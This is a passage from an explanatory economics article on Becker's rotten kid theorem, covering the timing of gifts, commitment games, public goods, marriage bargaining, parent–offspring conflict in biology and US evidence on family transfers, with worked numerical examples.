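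Economists have applied the same argument to governments. In Bruce and Waldman's example, described in a VoxEU column, people who can receive benefits as long as they are poor have less reason to invest in raising their income. A government that pays for training instead of handing out cash may save money later. Currie and Gahvari (2008) doubt that this is the main reason governments provide benefits in kind. They consider paternalism and taxpayers' concern for what recipients consume the leading explanations overall, though they allow that others may apply to specific programs.

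Payment in kind also works less well if the kid controls how much of it he uses. Perozek points out that in Bruce and Waldman's model, a parent can secure a diploma for her child just by paying for it, whereas real children decide whether to attend and how hard to study. In Perozek's model, the parent offers to pay a share of the fees, and the child divides his time between education and a minimum-wage job.

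In one numerical example, the child spends 31 percent of his time on education in the parent's first best, but only 26.5 percent if the parent can give only cash and can't commit to later gifts. In that case, the parent also borrows about 50 percent more than in her first best, to pay for larger early gifts that might encourage him to study. Offering to pay part of the fees can narrow the gap in study time, but even paying all of them may not close it, because the child also gives up wages while he studies.

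## Whether the giver should act first or last

In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, an old king gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and expects them to keep him in comfort. They soon cut his retinue of knights. When he protests that "I gave you all", his daughter Regan replies, "And in good time you gave it." Hirshleifer (1977), in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, used the play to argue against the rotten kid theorem, since a selfish kid who already has all the money he will ever get has no reason to behave well. According to Dijkstra, Becker had not discussed the order of moves in his early articles, and Hirshleifer was the first to point out that the parent gets her first best only if the kid acts before she gives.

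Lear's mistake is common. The law review article *Solving the “King Lear Problem”* (Means, 2022) uses the king's failed succession to explain why few family businesses survive beyond three generations.

### A kid who already has the money

Dijkstra works through the simplest version of Becker's case, with one parent, one kid and nothing but money. The kid chooses an action *x*, which affects his own income, b₁(x), and his parent's, b₀(x). She gives him *y*, so they consume

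U₀ = b₀(x) − y and U₁ = b₁(x) + y

The gift only moves money between them. In the parent's first best, *x* therefore makes their total income as large as possible, which means that

b₀′(x) + b₁′(x) = 0

where b₀′ and b₁′ are the changes in income from a little more *x*. If she gives first, the kid treats *y* as fixed and chooses *x* so that

b₁′(x) = 0

He maximizes his own income. What he does to hers plays no part in his decision, however generous she has been.

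If she gives last, he also considers how the gift will change, and chooses *x* so that

b₁′(x) + dy/dx = 0

At that point, a slightly different *x* would leave his consumption the same. The parent keeps his consumption the same only when the family's total income is the same, so her own consumption doesn't change either. The gift must then fall by the amount that a little more *x* costs her. This means dy/dx equals b₀′(x), so the kid's condition becomes the same as hers.

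For example, suppose the kid keeps *x* goats and earns 20 + 12x − x², since each goat brings in less than the one before. Each goat also eats 4 units' worth of the head's crops, so the head earns 100 − 4x. She wants them both to consume the same amount.

| | Goats | Kid's income | Head's income | Gift | Kid consumes | Head consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head gives last | 4 | 52 | 84 | 16 | 68 | 68 |
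| Head gives first, expecting four goats | 6 | 56 | 76 | 16 | 72 | 60 |
| Head gives first, expecting six goats | 6 | 56 | 76 | 10 | 66 | 66 |

The head in the second row makes Lear's mistake. The head in the third row knows her kid better and gives him less, but the goats still eat too much. The kid is also worse off than if she had given last. He would gladly promise to keep only four goats if she gave him 16 in advance, but once he had the money he would keep six.

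Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch (2011), in *Good Samaritans, Rotten Parent Theorem, Old Age, and Investment in Human Capital*, consider parents who have to give first. The parents pay for their children's education and would like support in old age, but the children can't commit to providing it. In this account, parents may try to shape their children's preferences so that the children will later want to help. This could work, but the children would then no longer be the selfish children the theorem assumes.

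### Two games that Becker may have meant

A head can also keep her influence over a selfish kid by attaching conditions to the gift. Pollak notes that Becker never wrote his model down as a game, and describes two games that each fit part of Becker's account.

In one arrangement, the head makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She names an action and a gift, and the kid can accept both or get nothing. Game theorists call this an ultimatum game. The head has to be able to commit to the offer, because the kid has less reason to accept it if he expects a better one after refusing.

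Such an offer can succeed even in the example with the van, where the head fell short of her first best whether she gave early or late. Suppose she offers the kid 33.3 on condition that he saves 33.3 and leaves the van alone. If he accepts, his utility is 8.40. If he refuses and she carries out her threat to give him nothing, the best he can do is take the job and consume 55 in each period, for a utility of 8.01. He therefore accepts, and she gets her first best. But if he thinks she is bluffing, he will spend his 100 at once and wait for her to give him 50, which would bring his utility to 8.52.

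The other game is the two-stage Stackelberg game that Bergstrom described, in which the kid acts and the head then gives what she likes. It needs no commitment and follows Becker's rules, but Pollak points out that Becker's conclusions then hold only in a narrow range of cases. The ultimatum game supports Becker's conclusions in a much wider range of cases, but it breaks two of his rules because the head commits herself and moves first.

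Even a head who can commit herself has to offer the kid at least as much as he would get by refusing. In the 2002 version of his article, Dijkstra notes that the economist Cox calls it "altruism" when the kid is better off accepting the head's favorite outcome than refusing it, and "exchange" when she has to change the offer to get him to agree.

The family in which the head earned 20, kid 1 earned 60 and kid 2 earned 10 is a case of exchange. Kid 1 refused to make a sacrifice that would have cost him 10 and gained kid 2 16, because the head would have given him nothing afterwards. If the head can commit to paying him, she can offer him 10, or a cent more, to make the sacrifice. He ends up with 60 as before, kid 2 has 26 and the head has 10. The head prefers this to the old outcome, in which she and kid 2 had 15 each, but she would have liked each of the three to have 32.

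### Why the head gets what she wants

Pollak argues that Becker's head gets her favorite outcome because "the rules empower the altruist", not simply because she cares about the others. If two people have 100 to divide and one of them can make a single final offer, a selfish proposer will keep nearly all of it. A caring proposer will offer more, but the rules still let her decide how much.

In other economic models, one side usually gets the whole gain only when competition is very unequal, as when a single firm faces many workers. A husband and wife can bargain only with each other. Pollak thinks that giving one of them the whole gain generally requires implausible rules, and this seems a fair objection to treating a marriage as a head and a kid. If the wife could make a counteroffer, the couple might still reach an efficient outcome, but probably not the one her husband likes most.

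In 1988 Pollak called Becker's altruist the "husband-father-dictator-patriarch". Becker denied that the altruist was a dictator, because the beneficiaries act voluntarily. Pollak later qualified the label for different reasons. In the Stackelberg game, the head loses her influence over a kid who is too rich to receive a gift. In the ultimatum game, she can't make anyone worse off than they would be outside the family. She also never has to force her tastes on anyone, because Becker assumes that she defers to theirs.

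### When each order works

A head who can't make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has to choose between giving first and giving last. Becker's theorem implies that the head should give last, while Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma implies the opposite. Dijkstra worked out when each order leads to the first-best outcome for every possible altruistic head.

Giving first works if and only if a kid's action affects only himself at the margin. Once the head has given, the kid ignores his action's effects on others, which does no harm if there are none. "At the margin" refers to small changes around the outcomes that some head would choose. For example, a kid who practices the drums until eight in the evening may bother nobody by playing for five more minutes, even if playing at midnight would wake the whole house.

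In the 2007 version of the article, the effects on others only have to cancel out when each is weighted by how much the head values it. Dijkstra also allows the head's contribution to be a payment for behavior that helps others, such as doing chores. The head with the crops could promise the kid 32, minus 4 for every goat he keeps. The kid would then bear the cost of what the goats eat, so he would keep four and receive 16, which is the head's first-best outcome.

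Giving last works if and only if no kid can change how much the head must give up to raise that kid's utility by one unit. A kid who can change this amount may gain by lowering it, like the kid who gave up his job to go sailing. Bergstrom's condition, conditional transferable utility, applies this requirement to a head who divides a given sum of money. Dijkstra's version also allows the amount to rise as she gives more, since a third hour of help with homework, for instance, may tire her more than the first. But the kids' actions still must not change it.

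The table gives an example of each combination.

| | No kid can alter the price of his own utility | A kid can alter the price of his own utility |
|---|---|---|
| **A kid's action affects only himself** | Either order works: a kid picks the better paid of two equally tiring jobs | Only giving first works: a kid chooses how many hours to work |
| **A kid's action affects others** | Only giving last works: a kid's goats eat the head's crops | Neither order works: a wife has her husband's reading light disconnected |

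In the last case, giving first would not help the husband, because once his wife had her money she would have no reason to care about his reading. Neither order works with the kid who can use the van, because he makes two decisions that require opposite orders.

Dijkstra assumes that the head always gives something, never reaches the limit of what she can give, and has a single first-best outcome. The table therefore doesn't cover kids too rich to need her gifts. It also applies only to one round of moves in which everyone knows everything relevant. Dijkstra suggests extending the analysis to several periods, since altruism is mostly found in lasting relationships.

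Faria and Silva (2017), in *Optimal Timing in Rotten Kid Families*, let the parent choose whether she or the kids act first. The kids in their model contribute to two goods that the whole family shares. When the kids have the same tastes, the parent should let them act first if they earn their own money. If they instead depend on her for everything they consume, either order gives her the first-best outcome.

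When dependent kids have different tastes, the giver should act first, and she gets her first best if the kids agree on how much of one shared good is worth giving up for the other. When kids with different tastes earn their own money, she can't get her first best in either order, though acting first is better if their tastes differ enough. These results imply that the right order can change when children leave home and start to earn, even if nobody's character has changed.

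### Governments

A government that cares about its citizens' welfare is in much the same position as the head. Since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 article, economists have asked whether a government should bind itself to a policy in advance or do whatever seems best when the time comes. The second kind of policy is called time-consistent, because the government never has a reason to depart from it.

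Dijkstra applies his two conditions to whether the government should commit to a policy first or wait until people have acted. If people's actions affect only themselves but can alter the price of their own welfare, the government can reach the best outcome if and only if it can commit to a policy. If their actions affect others, commitment will not produce the best outcome, and the government may do better to wait. If nobody can alter the price of their own welfare, waiting leads to the best outcome.

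For instance, a family that builds on a flood plain mainly puts its own house at risk. If the government decides on aid after a flood, it will want to give the most to those who lost the most, so people will take too many risks. It would do better to set the amount of aid beforehand, if people believe it will stick to that amount.

Waiting may suit a government better when people's actions harm others. Unlike a parent, a government can tax people as well as pay them, so a rich citizen can't escape its influence as a rich kid can escape a parent's. But citizens also choose how hard to work, and a government that waits to see what they earn before redistributing it has the same problem as the parent of a lazy kid.

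### Becker's list of assumptions

Becker (1977), in *Altruism, Egoism, and Genetic Fitness*, replied to comments on his 1976 article of the same name, but his list of the theorem's assumptions came much later. In the introduction to the 1991 edition of the *Treatise*, which Pollak quotes, he accepted that the criticisms by Bergstrom, Lindbeck and Weibull, and Bruce and Waldman had merit. He then named four main assumptions:

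- All goods can be bought and sold. Becker mentioned leisure as a good that can't be.
- There is a single time period.
- Parents give to their children.
- Parents choose after their children do.

The ban on bargaining, commitment and threats followed two pages later.

Pollak doubts the theorem's relevance because its assumptions are so restrictive. He also objects that the list of assumptions "appears designed to exclude the specific counterexamples" that critics had found, when it should have supplied what a proof requires. The items do match the counterexamples closely. The first excludes Bergstrom's lazy kids, the second excludes kids who spend too early, and the last excludes Lear.

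Some of the earlier examples meet every condition on the list but still contradict the theorem. For example, if a business makes money only when two siblings both invest, and neither does, the family stays poorer than it could be. This can happen even though money is the only good, there is only one period, and the head can give to both siblings after they act. The list also omits Becker's earlier assumption that each kid's well-being is a normal good.

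The list also excludes some families for whom the theorem holds. Bergstrom's condition covers a kid who turns off his loud music for his sister's sake, even though quiet is not sold on a market. Pollak is therefore right that the list is not a theorem. But it is fairly close to the assumptions of the simple proof, which also assumes that the kids' consumption is a normal good and that gifts remain operative whatever the kids do.

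### Parents and offspring in biology

Becker also used the theorem to explain how altruism could survive natural selection, even though an altruist gives away resources that could have helped her survive and reproduce. As Collins describes the 1976 article, Becker argued that selfish people will avoid harming an altruist if they would lose more in gifts than they would gain from the harm. Her altruism therefore protects her, even from people who are not her relatives. The argument is much the same for fitness (success in reproducing) as for consumption, except that a gift may raise the recipient's fitness by more or less than it lowers the giver's.

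Friedman regards this as an evolutionary explanation of altruism, including altruism toward people outside the family. According to Collins, Hirshleifer objected in *Economics from a biological viewpoint* that Becker gave people arbitrary levels of altruism. This is a serious gap, because the protection works only if the altruist gives enough, and the theory doesn't explain why anyone would evolve to give that much.

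In a parallel debate among biologists, Richard Alexander proposed in 1974, the year of Becker's theorem, that offspring would evolve to act in their parents' reproductive interest (Bergstrom and Bergstrom 2000, *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*). He reasoned that a gene for exploiting one's parents would not spread, because anyone who carried it would later have offspring who did the same to them.

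Richard Dawkins disagreed because full siblings share only half their genes in the relevant sense, so a selfish act can still benefit an offspring's genes if the offspring gains at least half of what its close relatives lose. Alexander accepted this but also argued that parents can impose their will because they are bigger and stronger than their young, whereas the head of the family in Becker's model prevails through wealth.

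Parents can lose despite this advantage. Dawkins suggested that offspring could lie about their condition, which their parents can only guess at. Amotz Zahavi suggested that a young animal could blackmail its parents by screaming until they fed it, since the noise might attract predators. Marcus Feldman and Ilan Eshel modeled parents who could take resources away from greedy offspring, much as Becker's household head can cut a gift. They found that this did not always make the offspring behave.

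### The lamb that bleats for wolves

Bergstrom and Bergstrom study blackmail in a simple model of sheep. A ewe has one lamb in each of two years. The longer the first lamb nurses, the better its chance of survival and the worse the second lamb's. If ewes decide when nursing stops, they evolve to maximize the expected number of surviving lambs. If first lambs decide, they evolve to value the second lamb's survival at a fraction *k* of their own. This fraction is ½ if both lambs always have the same father and ¼ if they never do.

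Suppose that after *x* weeks of nursing, the first lamb survives with probability 0.3 + 0.08x − 0.004x² and the second with probability 0.8 − 0.004x².

| Who decides | Weeks of nursing | First lamb survives | Second lamb survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| First lamb, same father | 6.7 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| First lamb, different fathers | 8 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.23 |

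Now suppose the lambs have different fathers, and a first lamb bleats until a wolf comes if its mother stops nursing it before eight weeks. A ewe who stops at five weeks loses the first lamb and can expect only 0.70 surviving lambs, so she does better to keep nursing it until eight weeks.

Carrying out this threat would kill the lamb, so a rational lamb would not do it and a rational ewe would ignore the threat. But a lamb whose genes make it bleat is committed to bleating, a kind of commitment that is not allowed under Becker's rules and that human kids would find hard to imitate. Here the offspring gains from being committed, whereas in the ultimatum game the head did.

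Whether blackmail lasts depends on how sheep inherit their behavior. In the model, one gene controls how a sheep behaves as a lamb and another controls how it behaves as a mother. If mutations change only one of these genes at a time, any nursing period from five to eight weeks can persist. A lamb that demanded more than ewes offer would bleat and die, and a ewe that offered less than lambs demand would lose her first lamb.

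The result changes if sheep always inherit the two genes together. A new pair might make lambs accept whatever their mothers offer and make ewes stop nursing at five weeks. When this pair is rare, half of a carrier's first lambs inherit it and accept the shorter period, while wolves kill the other half, which bleat. The carrier has 1.00 expected survivors, fewer than the 1.23 of an ordinary ewe, but an average of 0.65 survivors carry the new pair. An ordinary ewe passes each copy of her genes to an average of only 0.61 survivors, so the new pair spreads until all ewes stop nursing at five weeks.

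Bergstrom and Bergstrom find that this advantage shrinks as inheritance separates the two genes more often. In the example, the new pair can replace eight weeks of nursing only if the genes separate less than about 5.5 percent of the time. Genes on different chromosomes separate half the time, so the lambs' blackmail can last.

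## Shared goods and all-or-nothing decisions

The theorem can fail even when the head gives last, if a kid can change how much utility he gets from each dollar. In *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection*, Cornes and Silva (1999) describe a family where this seems not to matter. The kids affect one another only by paying toward something they all use, such as heating. It is a pure public good, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for the others. A dollar also adds the same amount of it whoever pays.

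### Paying for the heating

Two kids have a combined income of Y and together spend Q on heating. Kid *i* spends xᵢ on himself, and his utility, Uᵢ(xᵢ, Q), need not satisfy conditional transferable utility. After the kids pay for the heating, the head moves money between them. Unlike Becker's head, she can take as well as give, and she spends nothing on herself.

Without the parent, the kids would buy too little heating, since each would pay a full dollar for a dollar's worth of warmth that both enjoy. At the efficient amount, what each kid would give up for another dollar's worth of heating adds up to one dollar across the two kids. This is called the Samuelson condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson.

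By the time the head acts, the heating money has been spent and she has Y − Q to divide. Her division depends on Q but not on who paid, so kid *i* ends up with xᵢ(Q). A kid who contributes another dollar therefore loses only the amount by which his own share falls, and he keeps contributing until another dollar of heating is worth just that much to him. The two shares always add up to Y − Q, so when Q rises by a dollar, the kids' losses add up to one dollar. The amounts the kids would give up for another dollar of heating must then also add up to one dollar, which is the Samuelson condition.

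The head has no reason to want a different amount either. She cares only about the kids' utilities, and at this point a little more heating would leave each kid's utility unchanged.

Dijkstra explains why the argument needs a single shared total. In a family with *n* kids, the head's first best requires that a small change in any kid's action leave every kid's utility unchanged after the head adjusts her transfers. That makes *n*² conditions, and the kids' own choices satisfy only *n* of them. If the actions all add to the same total, the *n*² conditions reduce to *n*. When the head only divides money, Dijkstra finds no other exception to Bergstrom's condition.

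For example, let kid 1 have 70 and kid 2 have 50, and let each kid's utility be

ln xᵢ + ½ ln Q

Without a head, the two kids contribute 22 and 2 to heating. A head who counts their utilities equally splits whatever is left in half, so a dollar of heating costs each kid 50 cents, and together they contribute 40. They could divide the 40 in many ways. If kid 1 pays all of it, the head moves 10 from kid 2 to him, and each kid still has 40 to spend on himself.

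The result can fail if the head also spends money on herself. Suppose she gets no benefit from the kids' heating and splits the money left after heating equally among herself and the two kids. Each kid then pays only a third of the heating cost, and the head pays the rest. If the family has 120, the kids still spend 40 on heating, but she would have chosen 30.

### One kid pays for everything

Cornes and Silva's argument assumes that every kid contributes something. Chiappori and Werning replied that all of them almost never do. Each kid has his own condition for the best total, so with two kids there are two equations but only one unknown, the total Q. Unless the same total happens to suit both kids, at least one contributes nothing, which economists call a corner solution.

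In Chiappori and Werning's simplest example, kid *i* has the utility

ln xᵢ + aᵢφ(Q)

where aᵢ measures how much he cares about the shared good and φ rises with Q, but more and more slowly. The head maximizes a weighted sum of the kids' utilities, so she gives each kid a fixed fraction of Y − Q. Kid *i* would like the total to satisfy

1/aᵢ = (Y − Q)φ′(Q)

The right-hand side is the same for both kids, so no value of Q satisfies both equations unless a₁ equals a₂. The head's weights have dropped out, so she can't solve the problem by favoring one kid.

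Suppose the kids again have 70 and 50 and φ is again the logarithm, but kid 1 now cares twice as much about heating as kid 2 (a₁ = 1 and a₂ = ½). Kid 1 wants to spend 60 on heating and kid 2 wants to spend 40. If the total were 40, kid 1 would add to it. When it reaches 60, kid 2 would like to take some money out, but he can only put money in, so kid 1 pays the whole 60.

| | Kid 1 pays | Kid 2 pays | Kid 1 spends on himself | Kid 2 spends on himself | Head's utility |
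|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 35 | 0 | 35 | 50 | 12.80 |
| Head divides last | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 12.94 |
| Head's first best | 51.4 in total | | 34.3 | 34.3 | 12.98 |

The family now spends too much on heating. Both kids would be better off if the family spent only 50 on it, with 36.5 going to kid 1 and 33.5 to kid 2. But if kid 1 cut the heating to 50, the head would give each kid 35, and kid 1 prefers the warmer house to that.

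Faria and Silva find the same pattern with two shared goods. The kid who values them most pays for both and acts as a "dictator", because the family ends up with the amounts he likes best. They also call him a natural leader, reasoning that his siblings show their agreement by contributing nothing. That seems too generous, since Kid 2 contributes nothing because he thinks the family already spends too much on heating, and he would cut it if he could.

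In some families, everyone contributes. Chiappori and Werning show that Cornes and Silva's result holds if the kids have identical tastes and the head treats them alike. In another of their examples, the kids' tastes can differ if the head cares less about the kid who cares more about the shared good, in exactly the right proportion. The utilities in that example do not have Bergstrom's form, so Cornes and Silva found something new. But a slight change in one kid's tastes would make the proportion wrong.

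Dijkstra notes that many divisions of the cost are possible if the kids' conditions agree, but nobody can satisfy all the conditions if they disagree.

A small disagreement, however, causes little inefficiency. If a₁ were 0.52 instead of 1, kid 1 would still pay for all the heating, but he would buy 41.1, close to the 40.5 the head would have chosen. The head would also compensate him for paying, so kid 2 would gain nothing by leaving the bill to him. Chiappori and Werning's objection therefore refutes the claim that contributions are exactly efficient whatever the kids' tastes, but it is much weaker against the claim that contributions are roughly efficient when the kids have similar tastes.

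### Two families joined by marriage

Cremer and Roeder (2014), in *Rotten Spouses, Family Transfers and Public Goods*, consider a married couple who depend on different heads, since each spouse will receive a bequest from their own parent. Each spouse divides their time among paid work, housework that benefits both spouses, and caring for their own parent. The spouses are selfish, even toward each other. Each parent cares as much about their child's welfare as their own, and decides on the bequest last.

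Each parent leaves a bequest that lets parent and child consume the same amount. A spouse who gives up $20 of pay to do housework therefore gets $10 back through a larger bequest. Through the same adjustment, the spouse gets half the benefit and bears half the cost of looking after the parent, so the parent receives the efficient amount of attention.

The outcome for housework is more surprising. Suppose each spouse could earn 60 by working full time, and ignore the time they spend with their parents. Let G be the total pay the couple gives up to do housework, and let each spouse's utility be ¼ ln G plus the logarithm of his or her own consumption.

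| | First spouse's family | Second spouse's family |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's wealth | 110 | 130 |
| Pay given up for housework | 10 | 30 |
| Pay earned | 50 | 30 |
| Bequest | 30 | 50 |
| Spouse consumes | 80 | 80 |
| Parent consumes | 80 | 80 |

All four people consume the same amount, although one parent started with 20 more than the other and neither cares about the other's family. The spouse with the richer parent does more housework. If that spouse still consumed more than the other, he or she would value a dollar of pay less and give up more pay for housework until the difference disappeared. The amount of housework is also efficient, because each spouse gets half the total benefit and bears half the cost.

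Corner solutions can occur here too, but for a different reason. The richer parent's child can even out the difference in wealth only by doing more housework, and there is a limit to how much the child will do. In the example, the equality holds as long as the poorer parent has at least 92. If the poorer parent has only 70, the richer parent's child does all the housework. One spouse and parent then consume 65 each, while the other spouse and parent consume 76 each. Cremer and Roeder show that a government could restore equality without making the parents equally rich. Moving 12.2 from the richer parent to the poorer one would be just enough, and the couple's division of housework would offset the remaining difference.

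Chiappori and Werning's objection about tastes is weaker in this case. Siblings with one head all draw on the same money, so each one's consumption depends only on the total they contribute. The spouses draw on separate family funds, and each can adjust their own housework to suit themselves, so the two equations now have two unknowns.

Cremer and Roeder assume that the spouses have the same tastes, but efficiency doesn't require this. Suppose the first spouse cares a little more about the home, with a weight of 0.3 instead of ¼. Both spouses still do some housework, giving up 43.2 of pay in total, which is still the efficient amount. But consumption is no longer equal, since the first spouse and his or her parent consume 72 each, while the second spouse and parent consume 86.4 each. It would take a larger difference in tastes to make the amount of housework inefficient.

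When the spouses' wages differ, it is efficient for the lower-paid spouse to do all the housework, but Cremer and Roeder find that both may do some, or that the better-paid spouse may do it all. Even if the lower-paid spouse does all of it, the amount is almost never exactly efficient. If the spouses have similar wages and their parents have similar wealth, the outcome is close to efficient and close to equal.

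### Moving to another city

Some of a couple's decisions, such as whether to move to another city, are all-or-nothing, while others, such as how much housework to do, can be adjusted gradually. Faria and Silva list all-or-nothing choices among the cases in which the rotten kid theorem fails, and cite a 2003 article that Pollak wrote with the economist Shelly Lundberg.

Economists often expect couples to reach efficient outcomes because spouses deal with each other repeatedly in similar circumstances. Lundberg and Pollak argued that this reasoning fails when a decision changes the spouses' future bargaining power. Their main example is a two-earner couple deciding where to live. The couple first chooses a location and then bargains over how to divide what they have there.

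Suppose the husband earns 55 and the wife earns 45, and living together is worth another 30 to each of them. In another city he would earn 75 and she would earn 35, so moving would raise their joint income by 10.

If bargaining failed, they would separate and each would live on his or her own pay. Suppose they split the gains from staying together equally. Each gains 30 from living together, so each keeps his or her own pay, whichever city they live in.

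| | Husband's pay | Wife's pay | Husband's total | Wife's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay | 55 | 45 | 85 | 75 |
| They move | 75 | 35 | 105 | 65 |
| They move and he pays her 15 | 75 | 35 | 90 | 80 |

The wife foresees that she would end up with 65 after the move, so she refuses to go. Her husband would have only 75 if he went alone, so he stays with her.

Both would prefer to move if he paid her 15 a year afterward, but he can't bind himself to that promise. Once they had moved, he could insist that each of them keep their own pay. She would accept the resulting 65 because she would have only 35 if she left him, so she can't rely on his promise. If he could make it binding, they would move.

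Keeping the option of returning to her old job would not be enough. She could then expect 45 on her own, and her share after the move would rise to 70, which is still less than the 75 she has now. The move would strengthen his position even if it did not weaken hers.

The lack of binding promises can also break up a marriage. Suppose the other city offers him 90 and her only 5. He would have 90 if he went alone and 85 if he stayed, so he wants to go. She would have 35 if she followed him and 45 if she didn't, so they separate. Both would do better if he stayed and she paid him 10 a year, which would give him 95 and her 65. But once he had turned down the job, she would have no reason to keep paying.

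Conflicts over moving may well be common. Foerster and Ulbricht (2023), in *The Colocation Friction*, estimate that the need to find two jobs in one place reduces US women's short-term earnings gains from moving by 76 percent. It also discourages couples from moving, especially those they call "power couples". Their model concerns the difficulty of finding jobs, not of keeping promises, so it doesn't measure how many couples turn down a worthwhile move because one of them fears being worse off later.

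Lundberg and Pollak thought the same reasoning applied to education, having children and going out to work. If a woman leaves her job for several years to raise a child, she may earn less for the rest of her life. Her partner can promise to make up the difference, but she will be in a weaker position to hold him to it once her earnings have fallen. So they may not have a child even if both want one.

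The size of these decisions does not make the theorem fail, because the simple proof covers large changes in family income as well as small ones. If the husband were a head who wanted himself and his wife to be equally well off, each would have 80 by staying and 85 by moving. She would agree to move without any promise from him, because she would know that he would want to share the gain.

Lundberg and Pollak let the spouses bargain, which Becker's rules exclude. Their model therefore shows what can happen in a couple without a head, and a husband who cares only a little about his wife may not be a head. Suppose he wants her to have 40 percent of what they have together. At home she already has more than that, so he gives her nothing. After the move he would give her 3, bringing her up to 68, and she would still refuse to go.

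## Evidence from families and experiments

If the husband in the last example gives his wife nothing, the couple has no head and the theorem does not apply to them. The number of real families it could apply to therefore depends on how often one family member gives to another. Most of the evidence comes from parents and their grown children in the United States.

### How often parents give

McGarry (2016), in *Dynamic aspects of family transfers*, followed 10,064 children of older Americans from 1992 to 2008. The children were all adults living on their own at the start, and their average age rose from 31 to 47. About every two years, interviewers asked the parents whether they had given any child $500 or more since the last interview.

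In each round, about 14 percent of the children had received a gift of this size. Over the whole period 46 percent received at least one, but fewer than 1 percent received one in every round. About 7 percent of children with parents in the poorest quarter of the sample received a gift in a given round, compared with between 21 and 26 percent of those with parents in the richest quarter.

Becker's argument holds only if the parent makes a positive gift to every child, however the children behave. Most families with grown children don't seem to meet this condition in a typical year, even when the parents are well off. However, the survey misses smaller gifts and leaves out children who lived with their parents at the start, who probably depended on them more. A child who gets nothing now may also expect an inheritance, which the parent can still adjust in response to the child's behavior. Altonji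 and Villanueva, in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimate that parents pass on about 2 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources as gifts and another 2 or 3 cents as bequests.

McGarry also recorded what was happening in the children's lives when their parents gave. The table compares children who went through an event between two interviews with those who did not. The last column shows the difference between the two groups' expected gifts, where the expected gift is the chance of a gift times its average size.

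| Event | Change in family income relative to other children | Received a gift | Other children who received a gift | Extra gift per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | −$6,795 | 17.5% | 13.9% | $380 |
| Marriage ended | −$17,192 | 21.0% | 13.1% | $542 |
| Finished college | +$2,951 | 20.2% | 13.3% | $543 |
| Got married | +$15,076 | 16.8% | 13.2% | $275 |

Parents gave more to children who had lost a job or a spouse, as an altruist would. But the extra gifts came to only about 6 cents per dollar of lost income after a job loss and 3 cents after the loss of a spouse. Parents gave as much extra when a child graduated from college as when a child's marriage ended, though some of that money may have paid for the education itself. Newlyweds also received more, although their family incomes had just gone up. Weddings are expensive, so this could still be a response to need, but McGarry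 suspects that parents give partly to mark the occasion.

Siblings rarely receive the same amount. McGarry reports that in her earlier work with Robert Schoeni, only 14 percent of parents who had two children and gave anything gave both the same amount. They also found that poorer children tend to receive more. McGarry finds that the differences between siblings grow over the years, although one might expect them to even out as each sibling takes a turn at needing help.

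### The one-dollar test

Parents who give more to a poorer child may be altruists, but they may also be paying for something, such as company or help around the house. Economists call this second explanation the exchange model. When a child's wage rises, his time becomes more expensive, so a parent who pays for it will buy fewer hours, and her total spending could go up or down. The exchange model is therefore also compatible with larger gifts to poorer children.

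Becker's model of altruism predicts that moving a dollar of income from the kid to the head will raise the head's gift to the kid by exactly one dollar, because she bases the gift on the family's total income.

Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1995), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this prediction with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey that covers both parents and their grown children. They limited the test to parents who were giving money to a child, because the prediction holds only for operative transfers. They also allowed for differences in altruism between families that the survey does not record. Their model included uncertainty about the future and limits on children's borrowing, which give parents a reason to help now instead of waiting.

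"Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers" (1997) found that moving a dollar from the child to the parents raised the parents' gift to the child by less than 13 cents. About 5 cents came from the parents being a dollar richer and about 8 cents from the child being a dollar poorer. In Becker's model, these two effects must add up to a dollar. A parent who lets her child have 5 cents of every extra dollar in the family should cut her gift by 95 cents when he earns another dollar.

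The same three economists had used the survey for a broader test a few years earlier. In *Risk-Sharing, Altruism, and the Factor Structure of Consumption* (1991), Hayashi, Altonji and Kotlikoff compared four models of consumption that differ in how well people share risks and whether they are altruistic. They could not reject altruism for a subset of the families. This is weak support, because a test can fail to reject a model for lack of data, but it is consistent with a minority of families behaving as Becker described.

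### Is the test too strict?

McGarry (2000) objected in *Testing Parental Altruism* that even a perfectly altruistic parent could fail the one-dollar test. The parent can also use her child's income this year to predict what he will earn later. If he earns less than she expected, she may conclude that he will need more help in the future too, and so save some of the money she would otherwise have given him now.

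Suppose a parent has 180 to last two years and her child earns 40 in each. She wants both of them to consume the same amount in both years, so she gives him 25 a year and each of them has 65. Now suppose 1 of the child's first-year income goes to the parent instead. If the child will still earn 40 in the second year, her first gift rises to 26, as the theory predicts. If the drop in his income is permanent, he will earn 39 in the second year too. The family then has 1 less in total, each person's yearly consumption falls to 64.75, and the first gift rises only to 25.75.

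McGarry proves a general version of this result, in which the shortfall depends on how closely the child's present and future incomes are related. If they are unrelated, the one-dollar prediction holds. Altonji and colleagues had tried to solve the problem by estimating each child's long-run income from repeated observations, but McGarry doubts that researchers can predict this income as well as the child's parents can.

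She also found evidence that parents look beyond a single year. In the first two rounds of the survey that she later followed to 2008, a child's income at the first interview predicted gifts at the second almost as well as his current income did. Children in the highest bracket of current income were 8.3 percentage points less likely to receive a gift than those in the lowest, and the difference for past income was 7 points. The child's future income made no significant difference.

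McGarry's objection is sound, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. In the example, a permanent loss reduces the response from a dollar to 75 cents. If the parent had to spread her money over ten years instead of two, the response would still be 55 cents. That 45-cent drop explains about half of the missing 87 cents, and only if the child's income never recovers.

Her own estimates of how gifts respond to income are even smaller. Children with family incomes below $10,000 received $284 more than those with incomes above $25,000, or less than 2 cents for each dollar of difference. When she compared the same child at different times, the difference fell to $145, less than 1 cent per dollar. These averages include the many children who received nothing, so they are not directly comparable with the 13 cents. The second comparison accounts for lasting differences between children that parents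 know about but surveys don't record. If less able children earn less and also get more help year after year, comparing different children makes gifts look more responsive to current income than they are.

### What a selfish kid would gain

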